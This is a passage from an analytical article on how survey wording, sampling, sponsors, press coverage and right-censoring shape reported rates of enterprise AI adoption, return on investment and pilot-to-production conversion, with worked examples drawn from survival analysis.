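For example, readers could easily take both Wharton's 74% and McKinsey's 37% as the share of companies that make money from AI. In the Wharton survey, Korst and Puntoni asked about the return on generative AI "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership". Their top answer, a significantly positive return, includes "major operational improvements" as an alternative to clear financial returns. A company where AI had halved product design time could choose that answer before making any extra money.

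The 74% may be more reliable because nearly three-quarters of the respondents said their organisations formally measured the return, but the measures included many things besides profit. Of respondents whose organisations measured the return at all, 47% said they looked at employees' engagement or productivity, such as clicks and hours of use, and 46% tracked profits or losses from generative AI. The answers also varied with rank. Among vice presidents and above, 81% saw a positive return, compared with 69% of managers and directors.

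McKinsey's EBIT question is stricter, and it can miss real savings. About 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs in that function. Such a saving might be too small to notice in the whole company's profit, or spending on AI elsewhere might cancel it out.

Counting only "strong" effects can change a survey's result as much as measuring profit instead of productivity. In S&P Global's survey, 76% of organisations reported that generative AI had a positive impact on revenue growth. But when the analysts counted only a "strong positive impact", 46% of organisations had none on any of seven objectives, which ranged from revenue to employee satisfaction. The same list of findings includes an unrelated 46%, which is the share of proofs of concept that the average organisation scrapped.

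Results also depend on how one counts use cases between full success and outright failure. In Gartner's survey, 28% of use cases fully succeeded and 20% failed outright, which leaves 52% in between. The same survey could support a headline that 72% of use cases fall short of full success, or one that 80% avoid outright failure.

### Periods

Deloitte asked about experiments moved into production "to date", regardless of their age. A company that started 50 experiments last month would have a low rate even if it later put all of them into use. In the survey, 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their experiments into production, while 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months.

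A survey's definition of success can also include how long a tool lasts. Gartner (2025) asked how long AI projects stayed in production. In organisations with advanced AI practices, 45% of leaders said their projects stayed for three years or more, compared with 20% in the least advanced organisations. A tool that reached production and was shut down a year later would count as a success in most of the other surveys, but not under this three-year standard.

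The date of the survey matters too, and it can be much earlier than the date of publication. S&P Global's report came out in October 2025, but its 42% figure on abandoned projects came from answers collected in October and November 2024. Its 17% figure for the previous year came from November and December 2023. Anyone who cites the 42% as current in late 2026 is using two-year-old answers.

### When surveys ask nearly the same question

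Most survey estimates of the average share of AI projects that get from a trial to production are near one half. BigDATAwire (2022) gives 53% for Gartner's 2019 survey. Gartner (2022) reported 54%, and its survey in late 2023 found 48%, with an average of eight months from prototype to production. S&P Global's finding that the average company abandons 46% of its proofs of concept fits this range, because it means that at most 54% reach production, and fewer if some are still under way.

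The research firm IDC arrived at a similar number. Lenovo, the computer maker, published IDC's finding that 46% of AI proofs of concept had reached production. But ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid* quotes an IDC research director as saying that barely 10% had done so in the previous year's study. The director saw the increase as progress, but a fivefold rise in one year would be surprising when Gartner's figure had hardly moved in four years. Differences in the samples, the wording or the age of the projects could account for part of the rise.

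Surveys that use a stricter definition of adoption get lower numbers. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), from the advisory firm ISG, reports that 31% of use cases had reached full production, double the share in ISG's 2024 study.

The older Gartner results provide a baseline that most reports of failed pilots lack. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, about half of AI projects did not reach production. A forecaster therefore learns little about generative AI in particular from hearing that half of companies' AI projects do not reach production today. A rate of 10% or 90%, measured the same way, would be much more informative.

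### How the press changed the results

Deloitte's press release said that 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI "pilots" into production, although the survey question covered experiments more broadly. The News International's headline then changed this to 25% of pilots reaching production. The article itself reports the result almost correctly, but says "less than one-fourth" of participants. It also concludes from this that most AI investment is stuck in "permanent pilot hell", although the question was about the number of experiments, not money. The headline could still be right by accident, since Deloitte's result is consistent with an average of 25%.

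S&P Global asked respondents what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept their organisation abandoned before production, so its 42% is a share of companies. Its figure for projects is 46%, the share that the average company scrapped. That average gives a firm with two projects the same weight as a firm with two hundred. In the ten-company example, the average company abandoned 41% of its pilots, but the companies together abandoned 59%.

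Some journalists correctly reported the figures as percentages of companies but gave the wrong years. Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, reported a jump from 17% of companies in 2024 to 42% "so far this year", and CIO Dive also compared "this year" with 2024. Both date the figures a year too late. This Week Health's *AI Project Failures Surge to 42% as Companies Struggle to Scale* credits CIO Dive, but its headline presents 42% as a failure rate for projects. Its text says that 42% of companies were expected to abandon their AI initiatives in 2025, which omits the word "most" and presents a survey result as a forecast.

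Kahn's figure of 42% of pilots abandoned happens to be close to the correct 46%. The mistake is more serious for the trend. Suppose a quarter of all companies went from abandoning 45% of their projects to abandoning 55%. The share of companies abandoning most of their projects would rise by 25 percentage points, as it did in S&P Global's survey, but the average share of projects abandoned would rise by only 2.5 points. So the jump from 17% to 42% doesn't necessarily mean that projects were failing more than twice as often.

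S&P Global has described the end point in two ways. The October report says the average organisation scrapped 46% of proofs of concept before production. An earlier summary of the same survey, by S&P Global (2025), says it scrapped them "between proof of concept and broad adoption". Broad adoption comes after production, and the survey question asked about production, so the October version is the one to use.

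A writer can also give a different impression of the same result. Gartner found in 2022 that 54% of AI projects made it from pilot to production, but BigDATAwire's headline was that half of AI models never make it to production.

At least one popular figure, 88%, has no traceable origin. CIO&Leader's *88% of AI projects never leave the lab* discusses Lenovo's work with companies, but no original IDC survey with a matching question and sample can be found. Kahn attributed the same percentage to Capgemini. Without the original question, forecasters should give the figure no weight.

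### Predictions that look like results

Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. People often cite this prediction next to survey results, but Gartner had not measured any cancellations. The only data in the announcement come from a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents. Sbeglia Nin, writing for RCR Wireless, reported the prediction correctly in the text, but under a headline that more than 40% of the projects "will fail". A cancelled project has not necessarily failed, because a company might cancel one that works when a cheaper product appears.

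It is also unclear which projects the 40% would be a share of. Gartner complained in the same announcement that vendors were relabelling chatbots and older automation software as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. Many of the cancelled projects might therefore not involve agents.

An earlier prediction by Gartner looks less gloomy beside its own measurements. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. Two months before, it had reported that 48% of AI projects reach production, so 52% do not. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the prediction covered only generative AI and had a deadline. But a 30% abandonment rate would have been fairly good by past standards, and so would 40% for agents.

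Some survey figures are predictions, such as the 54% of Deloitte's respondents who expected to have at least 40% of their experiments in production within months. Executives' earlier predictions have been wrong in both directions. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among 552 people who answered both surveys. S&P Global's respondents were too cautious. In late 2023, 47% of organisations expected to have deployed generative AI by the end of 2024, but 60% had done so. Deloitte's 54% therefore measures executives' expectations in the summer of 2025, and forecasters should not use it as a conversion rate for 2026.

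Gartner predicted rapid adoption in the same announcement as its forecast of cancelled projects. It expected AI agents to make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024, and a third of business software to include them. Gartner evidently thought that companies could cancel a large share of their projects and still come to rely on agents within a few years.

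## Who answers these surveys, and how does that shape the results?

Two surveys that ask the same question in the same month can get different results because different people answer them. Selection bias is the error that occurs when the people or firms in a sample differ systematically from those outside it, and a larger sample does not reduce it. Deloitte did not pick the 3,235 respondents for its January 2026 report at random from all companies. A random sample of that size would give its 25% result a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, but selection bias can cause an error many times larger.

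The size of the error depends on how much more willing some firms are to answer. If a share p of all firms use AI, and users are k times as likely to respond as non-users, the share of users among the respondents is

kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

Suppose 18% of firms use AI, and they are five times as likely to respond to a survey as firms that don't. Then 52% of the respondents will be users. Collecting ten times as many responses would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be centered on 52%.

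### Conferences, clients and AI managers

NANDA's researchers recruited their 153 survey respondents at industry conferences, which probably attract companies with more interest in AI than average. Recruiting there raises the measured share of companies that use AI or have run a pilot. It could raise or lower the conversion rate, because more interested companies have more experience, which should help their pilots succeed, but they may also try riskier ideas and drop more of them.

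When a consulting firm or software vendor surveys its own clients, adoption among them will be higher than elsewhere because they have already paid for help with technology. The share of their pilots that reach production is harder to guess, because some companies hire consultants to extend projects that work and others hire them to rescue projects that don't.

Deloitte limited its sample more explicitly, to people who influence, make or oversee decisions about AI at organisations that use it daily. In its method statement, Deloitte describes these organisations as "on the leading edge of AI". This rule pushes the conversion rate up because it excludes companies whose pilots have all failed. Among the ten invented companies in the earlier example, F and H had nothing in production. Without them, the average conversion rate rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the share of companies with at least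 40% of their pilots in production rises from 40% to 50%. The conversion rate for all pilots together rises only from 16% to 17%, because F and H ran just eight pilots between them.

People who run AI projects are also judging their own work when they answer these surveys, which probably raises the benefits they report. The effect on reported failures is less clear, because a manager in charge of AI has a reason to play down abandoned pilots but also knows about some that nobody else in the company remembers.

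### Impostors and guesses

Some research firms pay members of online panels to fill in questionnaires, and a member who wants the money can falsely claim to be a senior executive. *Firm Data on AI* cites a 2017 study by Chandler and Paolacci that put the share of impostors in such samples as high as 80%. The share can be that high even if few members lie, when real executives are rare. If a panel of 10,000 people includes 100 senior executives and 4% of the other 9,900 pretend to be executives, the sample will contain 396 impostors and 100 real executives, so about 80% of it will be impostors.

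Impostors push adoption rates up if they guess that they must say their company uses AI to qualify. On other yes-or-no questions, impostors who answer at random pull the result towards 50%, which can hide both very low and very high rates. If they made up 80% of a sample, a true success rate of 5% would appear as 41%, and a true rate of 95% would appear as 59%. Deloitte's method statement gives its respondents' ranks and countries, but not how Deloitte found them or whether it paid them, so readers cannot judge how large this risk was.

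Genuine executives may have to guess too. Deloitte asked them what percentage of their experiments had reached production "in your estimation", but a director at a large bank may never have seen a full list of the bank's experiments. Companies may also lack detailed cost data. In a later Deloitte survey, 71% of leaders said they tracked their total spending on running AI models, but only 44% tracked the cost per unit of use. A company that knows only its total bill cannot easily tell whether a particular tool, such as one that drafts claims letters, pays for itself.

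It is unclear whether executives' guesses bias the results upward or downward. Executives may not know about the chatbots that employees use without permission, which would make adoption look too low. They may also mistake an impressive demonstration for actual savings, which would make the benefits look too high.

### Sponsors that sell a remedy

Most firms that publish these surveys sell something to companies that want to use AI. Deloitte's *From the State of AI authors* describes a project with "parallel report and marketing workstreams", in which AI wrote first drafts of survey questions and press releases, and people approved the final versions. Deloitte's *Turn AI adoption into AI advantage* promotes AI agent platforms such as Google's Gemini Enterprise. It warns that companies will soon lack "fluency and guardrails, rather than access". Consulting firms can provide training and controls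 to fill those gaps.

Survey publishers have different commercial interests. A software vendor benefits from high success rates. A consulting firm benefits most if AI is valuable but most companies need help to get that value, so low conversion rates and high hopes both suit its message. Deloitte put its 25% beside the 54% who hoped to reach the same level within months, and concluded that "the pathway to value is clear and achievable".

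The sponsor's interest probably affects the choice of questions and headlines more than the answers. Readers can partly correct for the choice of headlines by checking the full table of results, but they can't do the same for questions the sponsor never asked.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

A survey is representative if its sample matches the whole population of firms, either because researchers drew it that way or because they weighted the answers afterwards. *Firm Data on AI*, by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and twelve co-authors, comes much closer to this than the commercial surveys do. The team asked executives on four existing business panels the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank each run one of the panels, and Macquarie University runs the fourth, in Australia.

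The panels avoid several of the problems above. They cover business in general, so firms need no interest in AI to take part. In the United States and Britain, recruiters telephone executives to confirm who they are and where they work, and the executives are not paid to answer. The German panel draws its sample from the national business register. Most respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

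| Country | Firms using AI | No effect on productivity in past three years | Average gain expected over next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

The 69% counts any firm that ticked at least one item on a list of technologies that included robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 41% of firms used language models to generate text. The researchers also weighted the American, British and German answers by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. In those countries, the figure is closer to the share of workers whose employer uses AI than to the share of firms that use it.

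The productivity question was about sales per employee. Including the 89% that reported no effect, the average gain over three years was 0.29%. An executive who thinks AI has saved a few hours a week could still reasonably answer "no impact", because savings that small would be hard to notice among everything else that affects sales.

The expected gain of 1.4% is an average of very different answers. About 60% of firms expected no effect, 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected more than 5%. The researchers counted the smaller gains as 2.5% and the larger ones as 7.5%:

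0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% ≈ 1.5%

The few firms that expected a loss bring the average expected gain down to 1.4%. About three-fifths of the expected gain comes from the one firm in eight that expected "more than 5%", a share that assumes those firms gain 7.5%. If they gained 10% instead, the average would be about 1.7%. Over three years, 1.4% is a little under half a percentage point a year.

The same executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the three years, and by 1.2% in the United States. When the researchers changed only the respondents, putting the same question in the same words to about 3,000 American employees, the employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

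The evidence that the panels are representative is good but limited. *Firm Data on AI* shows that sales and employment growth on the American and British panels have followed national statistics for about a decade. But the researchers first adjusted the panel data to have the same average and variability as the national figures, so the match shows that the panel figures rise and fall with the economy but cannot show whether their levels are accurate. Executives who answer a central bank's questions every month may also differ from those who refuse, in ways that could raise or lower their use of AI.

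The survey gives much better estimates of how many firms use AI, and with what effect, than the commercial surveys do. Its main drawback for anyone interested in pilots is that it has no question about them, so it provides no pilot-to-production conversion rate.

### Why finance chiefs reported larger gains

A second study from the same months had more positive results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American corporate executives, mostly chief financial officers. Of these, 603 belonged to the panel of the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The other 145 came from a finance executives' association, companies connected with Nasdaq, and Duke's alumni. On average, the executives surveyed thought AI had raised output per worker at their firms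 by 1.8% in 2025, and expected 3.0% in 2026.

That is about six times the gain in *Firm Data on AI*, in a third of the time. Much of the difference comes from the question. Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, and subtracted one from the other:

growth in revenue per worker ≈ growth in revenue − growth in employment

Measured by revenue per worker, the productivity gain in 2025 was only 0.6%. If an insurer's clerks finish their letters sooner, the finance chief may report higher output per worker even though the company has sold no more insurance and employs as many people as before. Revenue per worker is also much closer to the sales per employee in *Firm Data on AI*.

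The remaining gap, 0.6% in one year against 0.29% in three, may come from who answered. Baslandze and colleagues weighted their results to match the economy's mix of industries and firm sizes, and the reported gain hardly changed, from 1.8% to 1.7%, so an excess of large firms or banks does not explain the gap. But this weighting cannot correct for respondents' interest in AI. If enthusiastic finance chiefs were more likely to complete a long set of AI questions, they would be over-represented within every industry and size group.

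Respondents may also overestimate the benefits of their own spending. Firms that had invested in AI reported gains 2.4 percentage points higher than firms that had not, but the difference in revenue per worker was only 1.0 point. Baslandze and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI improves work and quality first and revenue later. They point out that in each sector, the gain executives perceived in 2025 is about the same as the revenue gain they expected in 2026. This is consistent with a delay, but both numbers come from the same people answering the same questionnaire, so actual 2026 revenue would be a better test.

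The two studies have similar results for the typical firm. The median finance chief reported no productivity gain in 2025, and so did most executives in the four-country survey. The averages differ because a larger minority of finance chiefs reported gains. Baslandze and colleagues consider the overlapping results broadly consistent. The studies are not entirely independent, since the Atlanta Fed helps run both American panels and its economist Brent Meyer worked on both papers.

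Weighting changed the employment results much more than the productivity results. The average firm in the sample expected AI to cut its workforce by 0.1% in 2026. After weighting, the expected cut across the economy was about 0.4%, or roughly 500,000 jobs, because large firms expected cuts and small firms expected slight growth. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost nothing to 0.7%.

### Adoption rates from 3% to 88%

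Published estimates of how many firms use AI have differed by far more than a factor of ten. *Firm Data on AI* collects several of them, from US and British government surveys, McKinsey, Britain's Institute of Directors, and a joint survey by the London School of Economics and the CBI, a British employers' group.

| Survey | Date | Share of firms | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Annual Business Survey | 2019 | 3% | 13% |
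| UK Management and Expectations Survey | 2023 | 9% | |
| US Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | February 2024 | 5% | 9% |
| LSE and CBI: made specific investments in AI | 2024 | 25% | |
| Institute of Directors | 2025 | 49% | |
| McKinsey: uses AI in at least one business function | 2025 | 88% | |
| Atlanta Fed panel in *Firm Data on AI* | November 2025 | | 78% |
| US Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | December 2025 | 18% | |

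The highest figure is 29 times the lowest. A large part of that gap is due to timing, since the lowest figure dates from three years before ChatGPT. Adoption can also change quickly within a year. On the Bank of England's panel, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year. Among the figures for 2025, the highest is about five times the lowest.

Weighting explains some of the rest. If nine firms have ten workers each, one firm has 110, and only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% by firm and 55% by employment. Large firms use AI more often, so weighting by employment raised the Census Bureau's rate from 5% to 9% in February 2024. If the same ratio held in December 2025, the 18% would correspond to about 32% by employment, well short of the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The ratio in the 2019 survey was much higher and would account for the whole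 gap, but it comes from a different survey, taken when very few small firms used AI.

The employment-weighted rate is usually the better starting point for forecasting national output, because a company with 10,000 workers matters more to the economy than a corner shop. But this rate counts all 10,000 workers even if only one small team uses AI, so it can greatly exaggerate how much work involves AI.

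Question wording also affects the results. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, which also covers an office manager who drafts emails with a chatbot, so part of the rise from 5% to 18% comes from the new question. The central-bank panels show executives a list of technologies and count a firm as using AI if it ticks any of them. Someone who would answer no to a general question about AI may recognise "text generation using large language models".

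Asking firms whether they have invested in AI can produce a different figure from asking whether they use it. In Baslandze and colleagues' sample, 59% of firms had invested in AI in 2025, while 78% of firms on the Atlanta Fed's other panel were using it in the same season. Weighting may account for some of this difference, but firms can also use free chatbots, or AI features in software they already have, without recording any investment in AI.

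Selection alone probably doesn't explain McKinsey's 88%. If the true rate were 18%, the formula above implies that firms using AI would have to be 33 times as likely to respond as other firms. A more plausible explanation combines differences in wording, larger companies and a moderate excess of enthusiasts, though the surveys differ in too many ways to measure each contribution. Forecasters can learn more from changes within one survey whose questions stay the same than from comparing levels between surveys, so the ten-point rise on the British panel is useful evidence that adoption was growing fast in 2025.

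### What executives expected and what happened

Executives know more than outsiders about their own firms' plans, so their expectations could help forecasters. *Firm Data on AI* tests this by comparing executives' past forecasts of sales and employment with what happened at their firms a year later. It calls the forecasts accurate, but the slopes it reports are only 0.49 for sales growth and 0.47 for employment growth. On average, firms whose executives forecast growth ten percentage points higher than other executives did grew only about five points more, so the forecasts exaggerated the differences between firms.

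These slopes don't justify cutting the expected 1.4% productivity gain in half, because they describe differences between firms. The average forecast could be right even if individual firms exaggerate in both directions. Executives also have years of practice forecasting sales but almost none forecasting the effects of AI. Their expectations were still changing during 2025, when the three-year gain British executives expected rose from 1.5% to 1.9%.

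McKinsey provides the best comparison so far for AI, with respondents having expected workforce cuts about twice as often as they later reported them. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 39% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the coming year, up from 32%. If reported cuts are again about half of those expected, roughly 20% will report them in 2027. One earlier round is weak evidence for this correction, and S&P Global's respondents made the opposite mistake, underestimating how soon they would deploy generative AI.

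In Deloitte's survey, 25% of respondents had at least 40% of their experiments in production, and 54% expected to be at that level within months. For them to be right, the share would have had to more than double by March 2026 at the latest. Respondents to an earlier edition were more cautious. According to Kaohoon International's *New Deloitte Survey Reveal Paths to Sustainable Generative AI*, more than two-thirds of them expected to have fully scaled no more than 30% of their experiments in the following three to six months.

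Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026) announced the next edition, a survey of 3,500 leaders, on 29 October 2026, well after the deadline. The seven main findings Deloitte published do not include the share of experiments in production, so they don't show whether the 54% were right. They do include the share of leaders reporting revenue gains from AI, which rose from 20% in the January report to 28%.

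Other changes between the two editions make that increase hard to trust. The share of companies using AI to transform their business deeply fell from 34% to 25%, although few companies could have undone a deep transformation within a year. In the January report, 84% of companies had not redesigned jobs around AI, but in October 60% had done so to at least a moderate degree. Only 15% called the redesign extensive or complete, close to the 16% implied by the January figure, so the apparent increase may come from a lower threshold for what counts as redesign. If different respondents or wording can produce a nine-point fall in one result, the eight-point rise in reported revenue gains is weak evidence that companies made progress.

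## How does timing distort a conversion rate?

Some pilots are still running when any survey is taken. In a figure like Deloitte's, which covers experiments moved into production so far, they count the same as failures. This problem of counting cases before their outcomes are known is called right-censoring. It lowers the conversion rate, most of all when companies are starting many new pilots.

Spotify had this problem in its early years. Bernhardsson (2017), in *Conversion rates*, recalls that record labels doubted that users of the free service would ever pay. Only a small fraction had, and that fraction was flat or falling. But when Bernhardsson grouped users by the day they joined, the share of each group that had paid kept rising for years, reaching 40–50% in some of the oldest groups. The overall rate was low because Spotify was adding free users so quickly that most had not had time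 to convert.

### Growth in the number of pilots

Suppose half of all pilots eventually reach production, each of these takes exactly a year, and companies start twice as many pilots each year as the year before. After many years of this growth, half of all pilots ever started began in the past twelve months, and none of those can be in production yet. Half of the older ones are in production, so a survey of all pilots would find 25% in production, although the true conversion rate is 50%.

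In general, if a share p of pilots eventually reaches production after a delay of L years, and starts grow exponentially at rate g, then

observed rate = p × e^(−gL)

The number of pilots started by time t is proportional to e^(gt), and the number that are at least L years old is proportional to e^(g(t − L)). Dividing the second by the first gives e^(−gL). The growth rate g is about 0.69 if starts double each year and 1.10 if they triple. With a true rate of 50%, the formula gives:

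| Starts each year | Delay | Pilots old enough to be in production | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 8 months | 63% | 31% |
| Double | 12 months | 50% | 25% |
| Double | 18 months | 35% | 18% |
| Triple | 18 months | 19% | 10% |

Epidemiologists correct for the same effect when they estimate how deadly a new disease is, because some patients already counted as cases will die later. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch et al., 2015) gives an example in which cases double every two weeks and deaths are recorded three weeks after cases. Dividing deaths by cases then gives a figure that is too low by a factor of about 2.8. A pilot conversion rate is too low by the same factor if the number of pilots doubles every year and pilots take 18 months to reach production.

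The correction can work well. In Hong Kong's 2003 SARS outbreak, 17.2% of confirmed patients eventually died. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura et al., 2009) shows that the corrected estimate for 27 March, early in the outbreak's growth, would have been 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%).

That calculation needs the growth rate and the delay, and nobody has good estimates of either for AI pilots. If a survey finds 25% of pilots in production, the true rate could be 25% if starts stopped growing long ago and nearly all pilots have finished. If starts doubled every year, the true rate would be 50% with a 12-month delay, or 71% with an 18-month delay. If starts tripled every year, an 18-month delay would give 130%, which is impossible, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

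### A rate that rises because growth slows

Now suppose that growth in starts slows while the true rate stays at 50% and the delay at one year:

| Year | Pilots started that year | Started so far | In production by year's end | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 200 | 25% |
| 3 | 400 | 1,200 | 400 | 33% |
| 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 600 | 38% |
| 5 | 200 | 1,800 | 800 | 44% |

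The observed rate rises from 25% to 44%, although no pilot's chances have improved. A journalist could report in year 5 that companies had learned to make AI work, when they had instead halved the number of new pilots. Only 100 more tools will reach production in year 6, compared with 200 in year 5, so a forecaster who raised an adoption forecast because of the 44% would have moved it in the wrong direction.

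If a better kind of tool comes out and companies rush to try it, the observed rate falls because the new experiments haven't had time to reach production. A forecaster could easily misread that drop as a sign that fewer experiments will succeed. Growth also makes executives' targets harder to meet. If a company has 25 of its 100 experiments in production and the total doubles each year, it will have about 141 experiments in six months. To have 40% of them in production, it will need 57, more than twice as many as today.

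### Where the model fails

Real delays vary, and a fixed delay exaggerates the distortion. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, give the general formula, in which h(s) is the probability density of a delay of length s:

observed rate = p × ∫ e^(−gs) h(s) ds

If a successful pilot still running has the same chance of reaching production each month, however long it has been running, the integral equals 1 ÷ (1 + g × average delay). With an average delay of 18 months, the observed rate is about 25% if starts double each year and 19% if they triple, compared with 18% and 10% under a fixed delay. A fixed delay gives the lowest observed rate for any given average delay and growth rate, so the earlier table shows the worst case.

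But averages taken from finished pilots understate the delay. When more pilots start each year, most pilots are recent, so those already in production are disproportionately the quick ones. Gartner's average of eight months from prototype to production could have this bias. If starts were doubling each year and delays varied as above, an eight-month average among finished projects would imply a true average of about 15 months.

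The model also assumes every generation of pilots has the same chance of success. If newer pilots are better, the observed rate mostly reflects older, worse ones. The model treats production as permanent, although companies shut some tools down. It also assumes executives remember every pilot they abandoned. If they forget failures, the observed rate will be too high, which could cancel part of the effect of growth.

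Finally, a short survey window can lower the rate even without growth. The venture capital firm Madrona surveyed 150 senior decision-makers for *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), and 83% of their companies had converted fewer than half of their pilots over the previous 12 months. Some respondents may have divided by the pilots they started in that period. If a pilot takes eight months to reach production, only those started in the first four months could have reached it in time, so a true rate of 50% would appear as 17%. NANDA's six-month window could have excluded slow successes in the same way.

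### Following pilots from the start

The remedy is to group pilots by starting date and compare the groups, called cohorts, at the same age. In this invented example, companies start pilots each January, and researchers count them at the end of 2025:

| Started | Pilots | In production after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Abandoned so far | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
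| 2024 | 200 | 20 | 80 | | 80 | 40 |
| 2025 | 400 | 40 | | | 120 | 240 |

The latest counts give conversion rates of 50%, 40% and 10%, so conversion appears to fall sharply even though each cohort had exactly 10% of its pilots in production after one year. Across all cohorts, 170 of 700 pilots, or 24%, are in production.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, uses the unfinished cases too. For each period, it takes the pilots still running at the start and asks what share reached production and what share ended. In the first year, 10% of all 700 reached production, companies abandoned 30%, and 60% were still running. Only the two older cohorts have had a second year. They had 180 pilots running when it began, of which half reached production, a sixth ended and a third continued. In the third year, half of the 20 pilots left from 2023 reached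 production. The estimated eventual rate is therefore

10% + (60% × 50%) + (60% × 33.3% × 50%) = 50%

In practice, researchers would use months instead of years. A pilot that began five months ago would then count only toward the estimates for its first five months.

Abandoned pilots need separate treatment. The best-known method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, multiplies together the shares of cases that do not convert in each period. If researchers enter abandoned pilots as unfinished cases, the estimator treats them as though they could still convert. Here it would give a conversion rate of 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 77.5%, when the true rate is 50%. Bernhardsson compares this to mortgages, where a borrower can either repay early or default.

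Leaving out the pilots still running doesn't solve the problem either. In the example, 170 of the 420 finished pilots succeeded, or 40%, which is too low because failures tend to end sooner than successes. If companies kept failing pilots running for years, the rate would be too high. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that the finished-only rate is accurate during steady growth only if the delays before success and before failure reduce the two counts by the same proportion.

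Even good cohort data cannot quickly show whether conversion is rare or just slow. *Modeling conversion rates using Weibull and gamma distributions* (2019) describes a cohort with the curve

F(t) = c(1 − e^(−λt))

where c is the eventual conversion rate and λ is the speed of conversion. One cohort with c = 30% and another with c = 80% can both have 25% in production after a year, if the second is much slower. After three years they would have about 30% and 54%. Later estimates also depend on the oldest cohorts. In the invented example, the third-year figure comes from 20 pilots that began in 2023, and pilots that use newer models may behave differently.

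Correcting for timing doesn't always eliminate an apparent decline. Bernhardsson also analysed 1,836 startups, of which 13% had been sold or listed on a stock exchange. Younger startups had lower rates partly because they had had less time, but they still seemed slower to reach either outcome after a Kaplan-Meier correction.

### The closest thing to a dataset

No public dataset appears to follow individual AI pilots at companies from their start dates. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 deployments in *The Enterprise AI Playbook* but chose only successful ones, so their sample cannot give a conversion rate. Dated records exist for some other technologies. *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study of Multi-CI Service Adoption* (2026) tracks when software projects drop services that automatically build and test code. Fewer than half of each service's adopters had left by the end of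 the study, so it reports no median time to abandonment.

For AI, the best substitute is the US federal inventory. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked 1,332 of the 2,133 entries for 2024 to entries for 2025, mostly by title, and checked uncertain matches by hand. The matched entries include 171 pilots:

| Stage in 2025 | Uses that were pilots in 2024 |
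|---|---|
| Deployed | 51 (30%) |
| Still a pilot | 62 (36%) |
| Back in pre-deployment | 21 (12%) |
| Retired | 29 (17%) |
| Unknown or other | 8 (5%) |

About 30% of these pilots were in deployment a year later. Among the 80 that had been deployed or retired, 64% were in deployment. The eventual rate could be from 30%, if none of the rest are deployed, to 83%, if all of them are. This range is too wide to predict adoption with much confidence, but it rules out a 95% failure rate for this group, at least by the government's loose definition of deployment.

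The 171 pilots are not a true cohort, because they began at different times. An annual count is also more likely to include long pilots than short ones. A three-month pilot has only a one-in-four chance of being under way on the day of the count, while a year-long pilot is certain to be. Another 75 uses went from pre-deployment to deployed between the two inventories, and some may have had a short pilot that neither inventory recorded. Unmatched entries could also bias the result, particularly if agencies tend to rename or drop failed projects.

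Dates would solve some of these problems, but the government now collects fewer of them. The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) asked agencies when they initiated each use, began developing or acquiring it, implemented it and retired it. For 2025, OMB asked for only one date, either the start of the pilot or the day the use became operational. Agencies may also omit a retired use after listing it as retired once, so anyone who analyses only the latest file will miss older failures.

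### Cheap experiments

A higher abandonment rate can mean that experiments have become cheaper. Suppose a successful tool is worth $1 million to a company and a pilot costs $200,000. The company should try only ideas with more than a 20% chance of success. If it pilots four ideas with a 25% chance each, it can expect to abandon 75% of them and still gain $200,000 overall.

If the cost of a pilot falls to $50,000, any idea with more than a 5% chance of success becomes worth trying. The company adds 16 ideas, each with a chance of about 6%, and can expect about one more success. It now tries 20 ideas and keeps two, so its abandonment rate has risen to 90% even though its expected gain has increased to $1 million.

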